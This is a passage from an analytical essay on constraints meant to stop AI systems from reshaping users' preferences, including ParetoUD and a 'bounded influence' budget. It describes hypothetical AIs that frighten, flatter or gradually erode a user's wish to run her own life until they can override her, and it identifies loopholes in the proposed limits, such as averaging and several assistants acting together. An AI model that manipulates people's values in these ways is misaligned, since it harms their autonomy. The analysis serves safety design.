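| Bob, starting with his original values | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Derek | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry | Does nothing |
| The trusting reader | Ordinary news | Clickbait until she is disillusioned | Ordinary news |
| Diana, tired on the sofa | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| The man who drinks too little water | Does nothing | Indifferent, so may make him very anxious | Makes him anxious enough to drink more |

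The exception isn't very reassuring. Drinking two units of water is better than drinking one by every set of values the man could have, so the AI is allowed to frighten him into drinking two. He may well not want to become that anxious person, but his reward functions, like Bob's and Diana's, can express such a wish only indirectly.

ParetoUD is cautious partly because it counts a set of values as possible if any policy open to the AI could produce it, even a policy the AI would never follow. Suppose that months of alarming messages could turn Ana into someone who finds any unrequested advice intolerably intrusive. By those values, the AI's truthful warning about fees is worse than silence. ParetoUD therefore forbids the warning, even though Ana doesn't hold these values and would never come to hold them unless the AI manipulated her.

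More powerful AI systems can produce more sets of values, and each added set can rule out policies but never permit new ones. An AI that could turn Ana into anyone would probably not be allowed to do anything. Making the most persuasive systems the most cautious makes some sense, but this caution comes from imaginary objections to the advice, not from anything wrong with it. A designer could leave out values that only manipulation would produce, but would then need an account of which changes are legitimate, which the rule was meant to avoid.

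The researchers argue that if no action passes the test, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system. That is reasonable for a feed that turns people into conspiracy theorists, but less convincing for a personal trainer, which a single veto from a tired Diana would stop. The test never applies to inaction, however badly things would go without the AI.

### A budget for influence

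*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, assumes that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want. Its *bounded influence* constraint therefore limits the total influence and its speed. The paper proposes the constraint as a starting point and doesn't test it.

The constraint compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The difference at time t is

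Δ(t) = d(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π₀),

where d is some measure of distance between preferences. A policy is allowed only if the sum of Δ(t) over all steps is at most a budget B, and each Δ(t) is at most a limit δ.

Suppose Ana's attachment would stay at 20 under the baseline, and the AI plans to lower it by one point a year until it reaches 1. The yearly limit is 1 and the total budget is 5. If we measure how much the AI changes her each year, every change is within the yearly limit, but the sixth would exceed the total budget. The AI must stop when her attachment is 15, far above the gain of 8 from overriding her, so overriding her never produces a net gain.

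With only the yearly limit, her attachment would fall to 7 after thirteen years and the AI would take over. The total budget prevents this takeover, which the yearly limit only delays. But the budget wouldn't protect someone who started with an attachment of 12, because the AI could lower it to 7 without exceeding the budget and then override them.

This calculation follows the paper's description of the constraint, which limits how far and how fast preferences shift. The paper's formula differs from that description because Δ(t) is the total distance from the baseline at time t, not the change since the year before.

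| Year | Attachment | Change this year | Total change | Δ(t) in the formula | Running sum of Δ(t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 190 |

Taken literally, the formula rules out the plan in its second year, when the distance exceeds the limit of 1, and the sum exceeds the budget in the third. The formula also counts a lasting change against the budget again every year. If the AI lowered Ana's attachment by a single point and then left her alone, it would still exceed the budget in the sixth year. Given unlimited time, any permanent change, however small, would exceed any finite budget. To implement the rule in the description, a designer would have to limit how much the distance changes from one year to the next and separately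 cap the distance itself.

Averaging can also hide influence. If a news feed moved half its readers sharply to the left and the other half equally far to the right, the average position would not change and the formula would show no influence. To detect this, the designer would have to measure how far each reader moved and then average those distances.

The paper's other constraints protect Ana less. One requires that people endorse what happened, judged by their final preferences, and the reshaped Ana would. Another forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This rules out the flattery, but not a drug that changes her preferences without affecting her beliefs.

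### Setting and measuring the budget

*Constructive Alignment* leaves open the budget, the yearly limit, the baseline and the measure of distance, and describes them as choices that partly reflect moral commitments. The company that sells the AI is a poor candidate to make these choices, since it may profit from the changes it is supposed to limit. A regulator would be more independent, but would have to choose figures for millions of people who differ in how willing they are to be changed.

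Ana could set her own budget. She might let the AI change her taste in music without limit, but not her wish to run her own life. She could still change her mind in other ways, because the budget limits only the AI's influence. However, the AI would gain by persuading her to raise the limit, so she would have to set it beforehand. Any later request to raise it would need some check that the AI hadn't prompted it.

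Separate budgets for each system may also allow too much change in total. If Ana used four assistants from different companies, each could lower her attachment by 5 without exceeding its own budget, and together they could remove all of it. Somebody would have to track their combined influence, which would require the companies to share very private information about her.

Measuring the shift is at least as hard. If Ana's preferences are a list of numbers, one common measure is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under this measure, lowering her attachment to running her own life by 5 counts the same as changing twenty-five minor tastes by 1 each, since √25 = 5. If we instead add up the sizes of the changes, the change in attachment still counts as 5, but the changes in minor tastes count as 25. Neither measure reflects how much more Ana may care about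 running her own life than about the minor tastes, unless the designer also decides how much each preference should count.

When nobody can observe preferences directly, the paper suggests comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. For Ana, researchers could repeat the pricing method from the experiments on decision rights every year. But asking people what they want can affect their answer. In a classic experiment the paper describes, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than how many die, although the chances were the same. A company that chose the wording of Ana's yearly test could make a large shift in her preferences look small.

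### Teaching and therapy

Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. A good literature teacher wants pupils to enjoy books they would never have opened on their own, and a therapist may want a patient to stop craving reassurance. The Berkeley researchers mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems that may be valuable mainly because they influence people for the better.

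A ban on changing preferences would make such systems pointless, and a myopic tutor couldn't plan beyond the next exercise. Under ParetoUD, a pupil who would rather play football could veto the novel, even if he would later be grateful for it. A penalty would allow some teaching, but it would apply to a new love of reading just as it would to a new addiction. As with Bob and Diana, the numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

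*Constructive Alignment* suggests changing the baseline. For an AI tutor, the baseline might be a human tutor instead of no tutor. If a human tutor would have given the pupil the same love of reading, the AI has used none of its budget. This seems sensible for schools, where people have long argued about what teachers may try to change. Changing the baseline would be less safe for Ana if the designer compared her AI with a financial adviser who charms his clients into handing everything over.

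The paper also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already involve serious harm, as in addiction or violence. A small budget would block treatment of the addiction, but a large one would let the AI change other things the patient cares about.

One answer is to give each preference its own budget and let the patient raise the budget for the one he wants to change. For example, a man asks an AI therapist to help him need control less, because the need is making him ill. He can't let anyone else cook, drive or pay a bill. Over six months his attachment to control falls from 20 to 5. That is most of the change that the other AI planned for Ana, and much faster than one point a year. He chose the goal before treatment began, so he could reasonably allow a shift of 15 in that preference while allowing almost none in his willingness to stop treatment.
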